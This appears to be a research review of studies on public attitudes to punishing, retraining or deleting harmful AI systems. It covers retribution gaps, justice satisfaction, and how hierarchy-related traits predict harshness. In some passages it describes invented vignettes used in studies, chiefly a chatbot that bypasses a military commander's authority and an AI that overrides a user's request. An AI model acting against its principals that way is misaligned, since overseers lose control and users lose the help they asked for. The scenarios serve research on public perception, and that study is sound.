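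They reject punishing AI because less disruptive measures would bring much the same benefits, not because these objections show it to be impossible or incoherent. They would prefer to make a "Responsible Person" answerable for each AI system. By default this would be its manufacturer or owner, who would commit a crime by failing to supervise it properly. A public fund could compensate victims when nobody was at fault, as an American fund already does for people injured by vaccines. Whether the woman's brother would accept the conviction of the hospital's Responsible Person in place of the machine's is a question more about psychology than law.

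### Can people punish a robot without blaming it?

When people punish machines without a clear purpose, anger could be the reason. Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021), in *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, studied how people react when a robot confesses to letting people die. They ran two online studies, with 108 Americans and 106 Dutch participants, and then a laboratory study with another 106 people in the Netherlands.

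The robot was a Nao, a small humanoid. It said it had been inspecting the railway in a coal mine when it saw a runaway train with four miners on board. It could have switched the train to a side track, where one miner would have died, but it did not, and all four died. The researchers chose this ending because people expect robots to save as many lives as they can. The robot told half the participants the story in a matter-of-fact way. With the others, it looked down, its eyes glowed blue, and it said it felt guilty and ashamed.

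Participants rated how much blame and punishment the robot deserved, from 1 (none) to 7 (the maximum). For the miners' deaths, the Americans' average ratings were 3.13 for blame and 2.64 for punishment, and the Dutch online participants' were 2.59 and 2.18. All four averages were below the scale's midpoint of 4, and both groups gave lower average ratings for punishment than for blame.

The paper's title rests on a different analysis, which tested whether people's view of the robot's mind predicted their ratings. The combination of perceived agency and perceived capacity for feeling predicted punishment in both online studies, but did not reliably predict blame. In the American study, however, the result for blame narrowly missed the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance (p = .07), which is poor evidence that blame works differently from punishment. When the researchers also accounted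 for whether participants would have flipped the switch themselves, the prediction of blame became significant too.

In that further analysis of the American data, participants who thought the robot was more capable of feeling wanted it punished more. In the Dutch online study, they wanted it punished more or less depending on how much agency they also saw in it. Both findings pose a similar problem for the claim that people punish a robot because it seems unable to feel.

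In the laboratory, participants sat alone with the robot while the experimenters controlled it from another room. How much of a mind the robot seemed to have did not predict blame or punishment. Lee and colleagues suggest that people behave more carefully after meeting the experimenters in person than when they are anonymous online.

In the experiment by Lima and colleagues, machines scored 1.48 for responsibility and 1.42 for punishment, which doesn't suggest that people punish machines without holding them responsible. It is more puzzling that people hold machines responsible while considering them unaware.

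The laboratory study produced one result about motive. Participants whose anger rose more from before to after they met the robot wanted more punishment (r = .35), and so did those whose disgust rose more (r = .40). This is consistent with people punishing partly to express outrage. But the researchers examined many emotions and had made no prediction about these two, so the result could be a fluke and needs to be replicated. Angry people do sometimes act on the feeling even when they lose something by it. Ungless and colleagues describe a money game in which participants gave up part of their reward so that a computer that had cheated them would get less.

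### Which punishment do they have in mind?

The most common punishments for humans are fines and prison, and neither suits an AI. A fine requires the offender to own something. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider "electronic personality" for robots to settle who pays for the damage they cause, and the idea has been controversial since. Participants in a study by Lima and colleagues opposed letting automated agents hold assets, on average (-0.96 on a scale from -2 to +2). They also opposed giving machines physical independence (-0.55), and the researchers argue that criminal punishment is hard to imagine without it.

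The researchers see this as a second conflict, because people want machines punished but refuse to grant them what punishment requires. That is true of fines, and perhaps of prison, but not of deletion, since a system can be deleted without having a bank account or freedom of movement. Someone can therefore consistently want the triage system destroyed and refuse to ever let it own property.

Scholars have suggested several forms of punishment for AI. Abbott and Sarch mention censure, deactivation and reprogramming. According to Ungless and colleagues, the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed deletion as the equivalent of the death penalty and work for the public good as the equivalent of community service. Lima and colleagues think destroying a robot might work as a "robot death penalty" but doubt that "killing" an AI program would send the same message, since people may find a program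 less humanlike.

Some researchers have assumed that the public sees destroying a machine as a way of punishing it. In an experiment on self-driving cars, Adam Waytz and colleagues asked participants whether the engineer should be punished, whether the company should be punished financially and whether the car should be destroyed. They then combined the answers into a single measure of blame. Ungless and colleagues point out that this treats destroying the car as equivalent to punishing a person. They suspect that destroying a car feels more like punishment than deleting a copy of some software does, and in 2025 they called for experiments to test such intuitions.

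Whether people count retraining or deletion as punishment affects how to read the results of Lima and colleagues. One participant who wanted the AI retrained may have chosen "no punishment" because they saw retraining as a repair, while another who wanted the same thing may have chosen the maximum. Those who chose no punishment could also include people who would be happy to see the AI deleted but don't consider deletion a punishment.

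## Does punishing a machine satisfy the wish for justice?

People seem to feel less satisfied that justice has been done after punishing a machine than after punishing a human, according to experiments in Eng and Yam's *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm, but Not of Experiencing Punishment* (2026). John Danaher had guessed ten years earlier, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, that even people who did blame a robot or its makers would "tend to be unsatisfied by the results". If so, the brother of the woman who died in the waiting room could get the triage system deleted and still feel that nobody had answered for her death.

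### Why the wish may have no proper object

Danaher starts with the simple case of a drunk driver who hits a pedestrian. The driver caused the injury, is to blame for it, and has to pay compensation and go to prison. When a robot that works without human control injures someone, there may be no one to blame. The robot caused the injury but lacks the mental capacities that blame requires, and its makers may have had no way of foreseeing what it would do.

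Compensation is the easier problem. Lawmakers can make manufacturers pay whether or not they were at fault, or set up an insurance fund. Retribution is harder, because it has to match what somebody actually did wrong. Danaher's argument has six steps, two of which follow from the others, so it comes down to four claims:

1. When something causes serious harm, people want to blame and punish a culprit who deserves it.
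2. Robots will cause more harm of this kind as they take over more work.
3. In many of these cases, neither the robot nor its makers will deserve such blame.
4. When people look for someone who deserves punishment and nobody does, there is a retribution gap.

What people want and how much harm robots will do are empirical questions. Whether a robot or its makers deserve blame is a philosophical question, though the answer depends partly on facts, such as what the engineers could have foreseen. The last claim only defines the term.

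Danaher supports his claim about what people want with evidence that all human societies punish, and that people will pay to punish someone who breaks a group's norms. He also cites research by Carlsmith and his colleagues on desert, the idea that offenders should be punished because they deserve it. He extends this evidence from human offenders to robots on the grounds that people tend to see an agent behind events that no agent caused.

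Danaher argues against blaming the robot because blame requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, and he doubts that a program has the relevant kind of beliefs and intentions. The makers are hard to blame too, because learning systems can behave in ways their programmers neither intended nor expected. Large teams also build these systems, so any remaining blame is divided among many people. Danaher claims only that blaming makers gets harder as robots become more independent, not that makers are never to blame.

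A strict retributivist could object that there is no gap, because nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher concedes this but replies that the unmet wish to punish can still do damage. People may punish a scapegoat, and manufacturers could encourage them to blame the robot. People may also lose respect for the law if courts keep finding nobody guilty.

One solution would be to hold companies responsible for their robots as military commanders are held responsible for their troops, but Danaher warns that this can itself be unjust. The Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita was executed after the Second World War for crimes his troops committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly knew nothing about them. Abbott and Sarch propose a milder rule that would punish people only for poor supervision. But if the company had supervised its system properly,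 the victim's family would again have nobody to punish.

### Who gets the blame for an AI pilot's war crime?

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested part of this argument in the United States, Japan and Germany. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that an autonomous weapon could commit a war crime for which nobody is morally responsible. In their version, General Smith sends a combat aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and the others read that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

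The researchers recruited 398 people online and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention check, answered too quickly or were not native speakers. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were. They answered separate questions about causal and moral responsibility, which should have made them less likely to confuse causing a death with being to blame for it.

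Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI. But they held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human pilot, and held the general more responsible if he had sent the AI. The table gives both differences in standard deviations (Cohen's d). By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 is a large one.

| Country | Participants | How much less responsible the AI pilot was than the human | How much more responsible the general was for sending the AI |
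|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

The AI's average responsibility rating was still above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and did not differ significantly from the midpoint in Japan. The average of the pilot's and general's ratings did not differ significantly between the human and AI versions in any country. Participants seem to have had a set amount of responsibility to assign and shifted some of it from the AI to the general. However, only about 40 to 60 people in each country read each version, so the study could easily have missed a difference of less than half a standard deviation.

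Kneer and Christen conclude that Danaher seems to be right about people's desire to assign retributive blame. Their results support the idea that people look for somebody responsible even when a machine did the harm. But the researchers asked about responsibility, not punishment. Someone can hold a general responsible and want an inquiry or a resignation without wanting him to suffer.

The results also count against two predictions about whom people will blame. Sparrow thought that people are typically reluctant to call a machine morally responsible, but these participants were not. Danaher expected people to blame the humans behind the robot much more than the robot itself, but many participants seem to have blamed both.

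None of this bears on the philosophical claim, because people can be wrong about who deserves blame. The story also leaves room for human fault. Participants could reasonably have thought the general was reckless to send an autonomous bomber, and if he was, he deserves blame and there is no retribution gap. A better test would use a story in which everybody had taken proper care, as the staff and developers did in the triage case.

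Participants in this study easily found someone to hold responsible. So did those in Lima and colleagues' study, who wanted to punish both the machine and the people around it. In practice, then, people who want retribution do find targets for it. Their wish goes unmet only if punishing those targets leaves them dissatisfied.

### Less satisfaction than from punishing a human

Eng and Yam studied whether punishing machines satisfies people's sense of justice, giving medical triage as an example of the moral decisions that machines now make. In a pilot study, people saw machines as capable of wrongdoing and punished them for it. In Study 1, people felt less "justice satisfaction" after punishing a machine than after punishing a human. Studies 2 and 3 reproduced some of these findings. Eng and Yam conclude that punishing a machine does not "consistently restore a sense of justice" compared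 with punishing a human.

That conclusion is rightly cautious. Punishing the machine may still give a victim some satisfaction, and so do more for them than doing nothing. If only some of the findings were replicated, the difference may depend on the circumstances or be fairly small. The conclusion is also about punishment in general, so we can't infer from it whether deletion would satisfy people more or less than retraining.

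Study 4 tested two possible explanations. One is that people punish to communicate to the offender that it did wrong, and they may doubt that a machine can understand the message. The other is that people punish for retribution and want the offender to suffer, which they may think a machine can't do. Eng and Yam propose these as mechanisms that might explain their results, and neither is established.

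If the brother wants to get a message across, he might be more satisfied if the triage system could describe its error and acknowledge that his sister died because of it, but if he wants it to suffer, an acknowledgement won't help much. Research on revenge between humans suggests that the message matters. *Revenge against Robots* (Mulligan, 2018) cites work by Mario Gollwitzer and colleagues, who found that revenge is satisfying when offenders are harmed and realize that they brought it on themselves.

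A simpler explanation may be that people think the human who is really to blame went unpunished. This would fit the finding that participants held a general more responsible for an AI pilot than for a human one. If this explanation is right, the dissatisfaction has little to do with what machines can feel or understand.

Eng and Yam's results fit those of Lima and colleagues, whose participants mostly doubted that punishing a machine would achieve retribution. People with such doubts would not expect the punishment to feel like justice. Eng and Yam's results are harder to reconcile with Cogley's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, which suggests that people may want to punish sophisticated robots and be satisfied by doing so. Part of Cogley's evidence is an experiment in which a robot, Robovie, judged a game and wrongly insisted that participants had found too few items to win. Afterwards,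 65% of them held Robovie accountable to some degree, while nobody held a vending machine accountable. This shows that people can blame a robot, but Eng and Yam's work suggests that blaming it doesn't guarantee that punishing it will satisfy them.

### Anger that lands on someone else

People who get too little satisfaction from punishing a machine might take out their anger on somebody else. In a supplemental study, Eng and Yam examined whether dissatisfied participants would direct their aggression at innocent human bystanders. They do not emphasize displaced aggression in their findings, so for now it is only a possibility.

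*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (Kraaijeveld, 2019) describes a case outside the laboratory that looks similar. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. People in a city near Phoenix then threw rocks at self-driving vans, slashed their tyres and braked hard in front of them. Neither the vans nor anyone connected with them had played any part in her death. The vans belonged to a different company, Waymo, and presumably had different backup drivers.

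Kraaijeveld admits that nobody can be certain the attackers wanted retribution. They may have wanted the vans off their streets because they thought the vans were dangerous, which would make their motive closer to precaution. They also had not first punished the Uber car and found that unsatisfying, so the case is a better example of scapegoating than of what Eng and Yam were testing.

### Revenge for the victim's sake

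Mulligan, a law professor, argues that the law should care about what satisfies victims, and that satisfying them may require revenge on the robot itself. She imagines a society in which a generous fund quickly compensates everyone hurt in a road accident. The driver who hit you walks away and may never think of you again. You would have your money but might feel that something was missing. She calls what is missing satisfaction, meaning that the victim recovers the social standing that the wrong took away.

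Revenge is only one way to get justice. An apology or a court's public statement that the victim was in the right can also work. Taylor Swift, for instance, won a symbolic dollar from a radio DJ in a groping trial.

To explain why the robot should be the target, Mulligan describes a gardening robot that learns from experience and starts breaking windows instead of pruning bushes. Other robots of the same model behave normally, and not even the programmers can say what went wrong. She thinks the best answer to who or what caused the damage is then "the robot", and that being angry with it is as rational as being angry with a dog that bites the postman. Victims can't simply decide to be satisfied when somebody else is held responsible.

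She says we should punish robots if doing so turns out to give people the right kind of psychological benefit. She acknowledges that it might not, because people know that robots feel nothing. Since a robot probably can't show that it understands what it did wrong, she wants an authority or the public to formally recognize the punishment.

Some of the penalties Mulligan suggests resemble the harsh measures in this report. One is to erase some or all of a robot's memory and make it learn again how to behave, which is similar to retraining. Another revives an early medieval practice of giving the victim's family the animal or object that had killed their relative. The family could use the robot or destroy it with a baseball bat. Ungless and colleagues note that it is unclear how Mulligan's proposals would work for AI without a body, such as the triage system.

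Eng and Yam's findings weaken Mulligan's case, since people seem to get less from punishing a machine than she might have hoped. They don't refute it, because she has in mind situations where there is no guilty human to punish. Her case then depends on whether punishing the robot satisfies victims more than punishing nobody, or more than an official finding that they were wronged. Punishing a machine also falls short of a rather low standard, because even punishing humans can disappoint. Mulligan cites research by Carlsmith and others in which revenge made people feel worse than they expected, because it kept them thinking about the offender.

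The three-country study suggests that her claim that victims can't choose a different target is too strong. Participants held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI, so people seem somewhat flexible about whom they blame. But the participants were reading about strangers in an invented war, and someone whose own sister died may be less flexible.

### Should people act on the wish at all?

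Kraaijeveld thinks the important question is what people should do with their retributive feelings, not how to satisfy them. He borrows an argument from the philosopher Isaac Wiegman, which goes roughly like this:

- Anger makes punishment seem right in itself, whatever its consequences.
- Humans evolved anger because punishing had useful consequences, such as deterring people from doing wrong.
- We would therefore have this feeling whether or not punishment is right in itself.
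- So the feeling is no evidence that it is.

Kraaijeveld denies that our feelings can justify retribution for a robot's harm, but he accepts that it might be justified on other grounds. Similarly, if a faulty timer sets off a smoke alarm every morning at eight, the alarm gives you no reason to think there is a fire, though there may be one.

He concludes that people are responsible for controlling these feelings, much as they are for controlling unconscious biases. He advises people to rehearse a plan until it becomes automatic: if they hear that a robot has harmed someone and they can't identify anyone to blame, they will think that retribution is not the right response.

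Experiments on what people want can't settle whether the debunking argument is sound. Kraaijeveld accepts that the argument also applies to human offenders. If someone's only reason for believing that a murderer deserves prison is that it feels right, they have to find a better reason or reject the argument.

The data are more useful for judging his advice. His plan takes effect only when people can't find a target, but participants in the three-country study found two, so most of them would never have used it. To work for them, the plan would have to make people ask whether the target they had found deserved blame. People like the large minority in Lima and colleagues' experiment who wanted no punishment for the machine wouldn't need the plan. But Eng and Yam's results give everyone else a selfish reason to take the advice, because people lose less by forgoing a punishment that would have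 disappointed them anyway.

Cogley agrees that a wish to hurt is a poor guide but doesn't think this rules out punishing robots. He imagines future military robots that feel no pain but can correct themselves in response to blame. Destroying or disabling such a robot to express condemnation might not strictly count as punishment, since the robot can't be seriously harmed, but it could bring some of the same benefits. If people find it unsatisfying because they wanted to cause pain, he thinks they should question that wish. On this view, low satisfaction counts against Mulligan's reason for punishing machines but not against punishing them at all.

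### The "satisfaction gap"

Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap", which opens when what the law does about a harmful AI system falls short of what the public expects. Unlike Danaher's retribution gap, it doesn't depend on who deserves punishment. It could arise even if a guilty engineer went to prison, because the victims might have wanted something done to the AI. It could also arise if a court convicted the AI and people found the penalty meaningless.

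The philosopher Trystan Goetze writes that blaming something that can't be responsible is "merely shouting into the void". Ungless and colleagues answer that the shouting may itself help victims. They also cite evidence that bad feelings can linger long after developers withdraw a harmful technology. If that is common, a shutdown may protect people from further harm without making them feel the matter is closed.

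Eng and Yam's findings make the warning more credible, but they don't quite show a satisfaction gap, because the gap depends on what people expected. Someone who never expected punishing a machine to feel like justice may get little satisfaction from it and still not be disappointed. To measure the gap, researchers would have to ask people what they expect from a particular response and then ask how they feel after it.

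Ungless and colleagues also use "the public" to cover both victims and onlookers, who may want different things. The participants in the three-country study were onlookers, whereas Mulligan's argument is about victims. She cites research on lawsuits in which many claimants said they wanted an apology and would not have sued if they had received one. Some of the triage system's victims may also want an apology from the hospital, and deleting the system can't give them one.

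## Do beliefs about status and hierarchy make people harsher?

No published study appears to have tested whether people who like hierarchy are more likely to want an AI system punished, shut down, retrained or deleted. The most relevant survey found almost no connection between liking hierarchy and moral concern for AI. The rest of the evidence is indirect, coming mainly from judgements about animals, criminals and companies, and it gives reasons to expect either harshness or leniency.

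### Two traits that are easy to confuse

Social dominance orientation (SDO) is a preference for a society in which some groups rank above others. Researchers measure it by asking people how strongly they agree with statements such as "Having some groups on top really benefits everybody". They reverse the scores for statements that oppose hierarchy, then average the answers.

Right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) combines attachment to convention, submission to authority and aggression towards people who break the rules. People high in RWA tend to agree with statements such as "Obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues children should learn".

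Jarmakowski-Kostrzanowski and Radkiewicz (2021), in *Social dominance orientation predicts lower moral condemnation of causing harm to animals*, describe a theory that social dominance orientation (SDO) and right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) come from different views of the world. According to the theory, people high in SDO see the world as a ruthless competition and want to dominate those of lower status. People high in RWA see it as dangerous and chaotic and want security and order. In earlier research, SDO predicted prejudice against disadvantaged groups, such as the unemployed, while RWA predicted dislike of groups that seemed to threaten public safety.

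Either trait could make someone harsher towards the hospital's triage system. A person high in social dominance orientation might resent a machine that overrules a nurse, and a person high in right-wing authoritarianism might fear a machine that ignores the rules. But authoritarians don't simply dislike AI. *'AI Takeover… doesn't sound that bad!'* (Asbrock, Mayerl and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,027 Germans online and found an ambivalent relationship between authoritarianism and attitudes to technology. The survey did not measure support for punishment.

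### SDO and moral concern for AI

Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, expected people high in social dominance orientation (SDO) to show less moral concern for AI. They surveyed 300 Americans online and analysed the answers of the 283 who passed an attention check. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

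The table gives standardized coefficients for three of the nine outcomes. A coefficient of .30 means people one standard deviation higher on the predictor scored 0.30 standard deviations higher on the outcome, after accounting for the other factors in the analysis at that stage. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for running many tests.

| Predictor | Seeing a mind in future AI | Breadth of moral concern | Excluding AI from fairness |
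|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice against AI for not being biological ("substratism") | -.30* | -.18 | .48* |
| Belief that technology has something like a soul | .28* | .02 | -.38* |
| Identifying as a science fiction fan | .30* | .07 | -.36* |
| Positive emotions towards AI | .19* | .08 | -.29* |
| Seeing humans and AI as connected | .18* | .00 | -.15* |
| Seeing oneself as a global citizen | .16 | .23* | -.16 |
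| Having friends and family who put humans first | -.03 | -.09 | .15* |
| Feeling that AI threatens human identity | .13 | .07 | .01 |
| Feeling that AI threatens jobs or safety | -.10 | .02 | .06 |
| **SDO** | **-.10** | **-.02** | **.02** |

"Breadth of moral concern" covers twelve kinds of being, from family members to chickens and robots. The last column is the most relevant to harsh measures because it shows whether people deny that fairness applies to AI at all. Being a science fiction fan predicted this far better than SDO did.

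A modest link could still exist. The 95% confidence interval for SDO in the last column runs from about -.12 to .17 in standardized terms, which rules out only a strong link. The participants also leaned liberal and scored low on SDO, averaging 2.26 on a scale from 1 to 7. With few strong supporters of hierarchy in the sample, their views would be hard to detect. SDO also goes along with conservatism, so accounting for political views before testing SDO may have hidden part of its influence.

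The substratism scale includes the statement "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans", which is a belief about rank, yet substratism's correlation with SDO was only .16. Pauketat and Anthis had expected a stronger correlation because people high in SDO are noticeably more inclined to put humans above animals. Most people who rank AI below humans may do so because they think AI isn't a conscious being that can be wronged, and a person can think that without liking hierarchy.

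Political views are a poor substitute for SDO, but the evidence on them is similarly mixed. In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020), conservatives supported rights for AI and robots less than liberals and moderates did. Yet in the polls of September 2026, Republicans were less likely than Democrats to say that AI was developing too fast, so opposing rights for AI doesn't necessarily mean wanting to restrain it.

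### Animals and human criminals

Like AI systems, animals have low status and little power to resist. Jarmakowski-Kostrzanowski and Radkiewicz asked Polish adults to judge short stories in which people harmed animals. The first study used four stories and a representative sample of 400 people, and the second used thirteen stories and 324 members of an online panel. In both, people higher in social dominance orientation (SDO) condemned the harm less. People higher in right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) condemned it slightly more in the first study, but RWA had no clear relationship with condemnation in the second.

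The two researchers suggest that people high in SDO feel less empathy for groups at the bottom, which makes it easier to accept their exploitation. They did not test this explanation.

If the same attitude extends to AI, people high in SDO would object less when a company deletes a system, but they wouldn't necessarily demand the deletion. The animals in these studies had done nothing to deserve punishment, and participants were judging the humans who hurt them. A person who doesn't care what happens to the triage system might let the brother have it deleted, but might also see no point in deleting it.

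Research on human criminals is closer to the question because it concerns punishment for a wrong. Earlier studies linked both social dominance orientation (SDO) and right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) to harsher attitudes, according to *Study challenges assumptions about authoritarianism and punitiveness in criminal sentencing* (Dolan, 2025). But many of those studies asked only general questions, such as whether offenders should receive more severe punishment. These questions closely resemble the statements used to measure authoritarian aggression, so researchers may have been measuring nearly the same thing twice.

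In *The authoritarian personality model of punitiveness is inconsistent in predicting punishment preferences*, Andrzej Uhl, Malia Marks and Paweł Ostaszewski analysed a survey of more than 11,000 people in Austria, Czechia, Germany, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. Participants chose sentences for five specific crimes: assault on a stranger, assault on a partner, rape of a stranger, rape of a partner and evasion of child support. The options ranged from no penalty to a long prison term.

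People higher in social dominance orientation (SDO) chose more lenient sentences, especially for rape. Those high in right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) tended to be either lenient or severe, with fewer in between. Within RWA, people with more authoritarian aggression chose harsher sentences, while those with more authoritarian submission chose milder ones. SDO and RWA predicted sentences only modestly.

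It is unclear why people high in SDO were lenient about rape in particular. They may have had less sympathy for the victims, most of whom readers would presumably imagine as women. If so, a study of AI would have to consider the victim's status as well as the machine's. A person high in SDO might be angrier with the triage system for letting a surgeon die than for letting a homeless patient die.

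### A disobedient servant or a company's product?

People high in social dominance orientation (SDO) could be harsher towards AI if they see it as a subordinate. A machine that refuses an order or claims to know better than its user would then reverse the expected ranking, and punishing it would restore that ranking. In *Power Moderates the Effects of Social Dominance Orientation on Punishment*, Heering and Leone similarly expect such people to favour harsh punishment of humans because they are particularly motivated to enforce measures that strengthen hierarchy.

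Even so, people who want AI systems to stay subordinate may prefer forced retraining to deletion, particularly if it made the system more obedient, because they could then keep using it. In the repaired-fault test, they might stop supporting deletion once the system obeyed.

People could also see the same system as an extension of the powerful company that built it. People who like hierarchy might then be more lenient, because the company is near the top of the hierarchy. The main evidence comes from *Anti-Egalitarians are Lenient Towards Corporate Misconduct*, a 2025 paper by Jeffrey Lees, Simone Tang and James Sidanius, who consistently found that people high in SDO judged wrongdoing by organizations less harshly. This held across industries and organization sizes, and political orientation did not explain it.

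*Why are some people less outraged by corporate misdeeds?* (Dolan, 2025) describes the four main studies. In the first, 127 participants read five stories, including one about a transport company that knowingly shipped counterfeit goods made in sweatshops. Participants higher in social dominance orientation (SDO) rated the companies' behaviour as less immoral.

The reason people higher in social dominance orientation (SDO) were more lenient is less certain. In the second study, with 666 participants, they thought the companies had less agency, which partly accounted for their milder judgements. The third study, with 790 participants and a company that had done nothing wrong, found no link between SDO and perceived agency. The fourth study, in which 766 people read about a company that transported counterfeits, also found no such link, but people higher in SDO felt less threatened by the company.

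The finding that perceived agency explained the leniency did not replicate, so the leniency is less likely to extend to all machines that people high in social dominance orientation see as mindless. It may depend more on who committed the offence. If so, people should be lenient towards an AI only when they connect it with a company they respect.

People who favour equality may also be reacting to the company's power. *(Anti-)Egalitarianism Differentially Predicts Empathy for Members of Advantaged Versus Disadvantaged Groups* reports eight studies, with 3,154 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, that compared empathy for advantaged victims, such as corporate executives, with empathy for disadvantaged ones, such as factory workers. Egalitarians felt more empathy overall, but they felt much more for disadvantaged people than for advantaged ones, according to Kellogg Insight (2018).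 Under some conditions, they may have felt less empathy than anti-egalitarians did.

If people high in social dominance orientation (SDO) are milder than others towards a large company's AI, they might be protecting the company. Or they might be reacting normally, while egalitarians are harsher because they want to punish the AI's owners. The correlation between SDO and support for deletion would look the same in both cases.

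The two tendencies could also cancel out. Pauketat and Anthis asked about "robots/AI" in general, and some participants may have pictured a household servant while others pictured a technology company. If SDO made the first group harsher and the second more lenient, the average effect would be close to zero. But the researchers did not ask what participants had in mind, and a simpler explanation is that SDO has little to do with how people see AI.

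### An experiment to separate the two predictions

A vignette experiment could vary the system's obedience and its owner separately. In every version, the triage system gives the woman a low priority and she dies. In half the versions it follows the nurse's instructions, and in the other half it refuses the nurse's instruction to move the woman up the queue. The system belongs either to a small team at the hospital or to one of the world's largest technology companies.

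The table shows how people high in SDO should differ from people low in SDO if both predictions are right.

| | Small hospital team | Giant technology company |
|---|---|---|
| The system followed instructions | Little difference | More lenient |
| The system refused an instruction | Harsher | Depends on which tendency is stronger |

Researchers should measure social dominance orientation (SDO) and right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) a week or two before participants read the story, so that questions about ranking groups don't influence how they read it. They should then ask separately about shutdown, retraining, deletion and a penalty for the owner. It would also help to ask whether participants would still want the system deleted if its owner lost no money, since they might support deletion to punish the owner.

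The researchers could also check which group's answers change between versions. If people high in SDO are less harsh when a giant company is named, they are probably protecting it. If naming the company makes people low in SDO harsher and doesn't change the others' answers, the difference comes from egalitarians.

The experiment would need a fairly large sample. If SDO correlated with support for deletion at +.10 in one version and -.10 in another, the researchers would need about 390 people per version, or about 1,560 for all four, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to recruit enough people who score high on SDO, which Pauketat and Anthis did not manage to do.

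### Does disobedience itself offend people?

The first prediction depends on people minding when a machine disobeys. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 non-experts about seven invented conversations between a person and a chatbot. In one, a military user asks the AI whether the weather is suitable for an advance. The AI completes the analysis but bypasses the user and sends it to senior officers, saying that its analysis is better and that the commander's approval doesn't matter.

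Twenty of the 28 called this bad behaviour. They complained most often that the AI had acted without permission, but they also called it insubordinate or said it had bypassed the chain of command or taken control. Another five had mixed feelings, mostly because they thought the AI was trying to keep people safe and might have been right to break protocol.

Participants brought up obedience in other conversations too. In one, a user asks for help structuring a paper and the AI recommends chaos, calling logical consistency "a prison". Twenty-five participants thought this was bad, and many complained that the AI argued, forced its ideas on the user or ignored the request. Only 16 objected when a chatbot told a user having a bad day that people might find them exhausting.

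Banks writes that more participants saw the problem in this last case as an AI "not being appropriately subservient" or not being human enough for the job than as harm. The counts support this only loosely. Participants mentioned injury to the user 20 times, failure to do what the user asked 12 times, and insincere or presumptuous behaviour 11 times. The last two outnumber the first only when combined, and because these are counts of mentions, they don't show how many participants held each view.

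It is also hard to tell disobedience from malfunction in these interviews. People can be annoyed by a lift that stops at the wrong floor without thinking it disobeyed them. Banks says people may see an AI's failure to do its job as "functionally disobedient", which covers both reactions. The phrases about insubordination and taking control suggest that at least some participants meant more than a malfunction.

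Few of the reactions sound like a wish to punish. Many participants said they would walk away or use a different model, and many wondered why the user in the story hadn't shut the AI down and switched to another. They supported shutdown in a sense, but seemingly for convenience. The sample was small and included few conservatives, and Banks did not compare participants by social dominance orientation (SDO) or right-wing authoritarianism (RWA).

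*Psychological and Brain Responses to Artificial Intelligence's Violation of Community Ethics* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 40 Chinese university students read short descriptions of acts by a person or an AI. Some acts were betrayals, some defied authority, and others were merely odd, such as wearing a heavy coat on a hot afternoon. Students rated each act from 1 (totally immoral) to 5 (totally moral).

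| Average moral rating (1 to 5) | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Betrayal | 1.50 | 1.64 |
| Defying authority | 1.68 | 1.78 |
| Odd but harmless behaviour | 3.07 | 3.10 |

The students judged an AI's defiance slightly less harshly than a human's, but they still considered it clearly immoral. They did not react this way to strange behaviour in general, so they probably did not see the defiance as just another malfunction.

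Electrodes on the students' heads recorded an early brain response called the N1, which the researchers treat as a sign of fast, automatic moral intuition. It was stronger when a human defied authority than when an AI did (-5.1 against -3.8 microvolts, where more negative means stronger). For the odd behaviour, the response did not differ significantly between humans and AIs. The first reaction to disobedience therefore seems to be weaker when the actor is a machine, although we can't infer from the N1 alone what a person thinks or wants done.

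The students also filled in a questionnaire about their moral values. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026) groups respect for authority with loyalty and sanctity as "binding" values that emphasize group cohesion and social order. Students who cared more about authority judged humans more harshly for defying it, but their values did not predict how they judged an AI for doing the same. This may be because, as He and colleagues suggest, most people aren't used to thinking of AI as holding a junior rank in an organization.

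This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing whether people who value obedience are harsher toward disobedient machines, and it counts against the idea. The evidence is weak, though, because in a sample of 40 a correlation has to be above about .31 to be statistically significant, even before the correction for multiple tests that the researchers applied. Valuing authority is also different from wanting one's own group on top. If unfamiliarity explains the result, it may change as more people work with AI assistants that take instructions and sometimes refuse them.

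### AI as a threat to human status

People might also resent a machine for being too good at its job. Psychologists distinguish realistic threats, which affect things like jobs and safety, from identity threats, which affect what makes a group distinctive. Pauketat and Anthis cite experiments in which people felt a realistic threat from robots that outperformed humans on physical and mental tasks or acted more autonomously. Very human-like robots could threaten people's sense that humans are unique. In another study they cite, people who believed more strongly in human uniqueness had more negative attitudes towards AI and were less willing to attribute emotions to it.

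In their own survey, neither kind of threat reliably predicted moral concern. People who felt that AI threatened human identity saw slightly more of a mind in future AI, rather than less as expected. This was the clearest hint of a link, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. If the link is real, people may find AI threatening because they expect it to have a mind.

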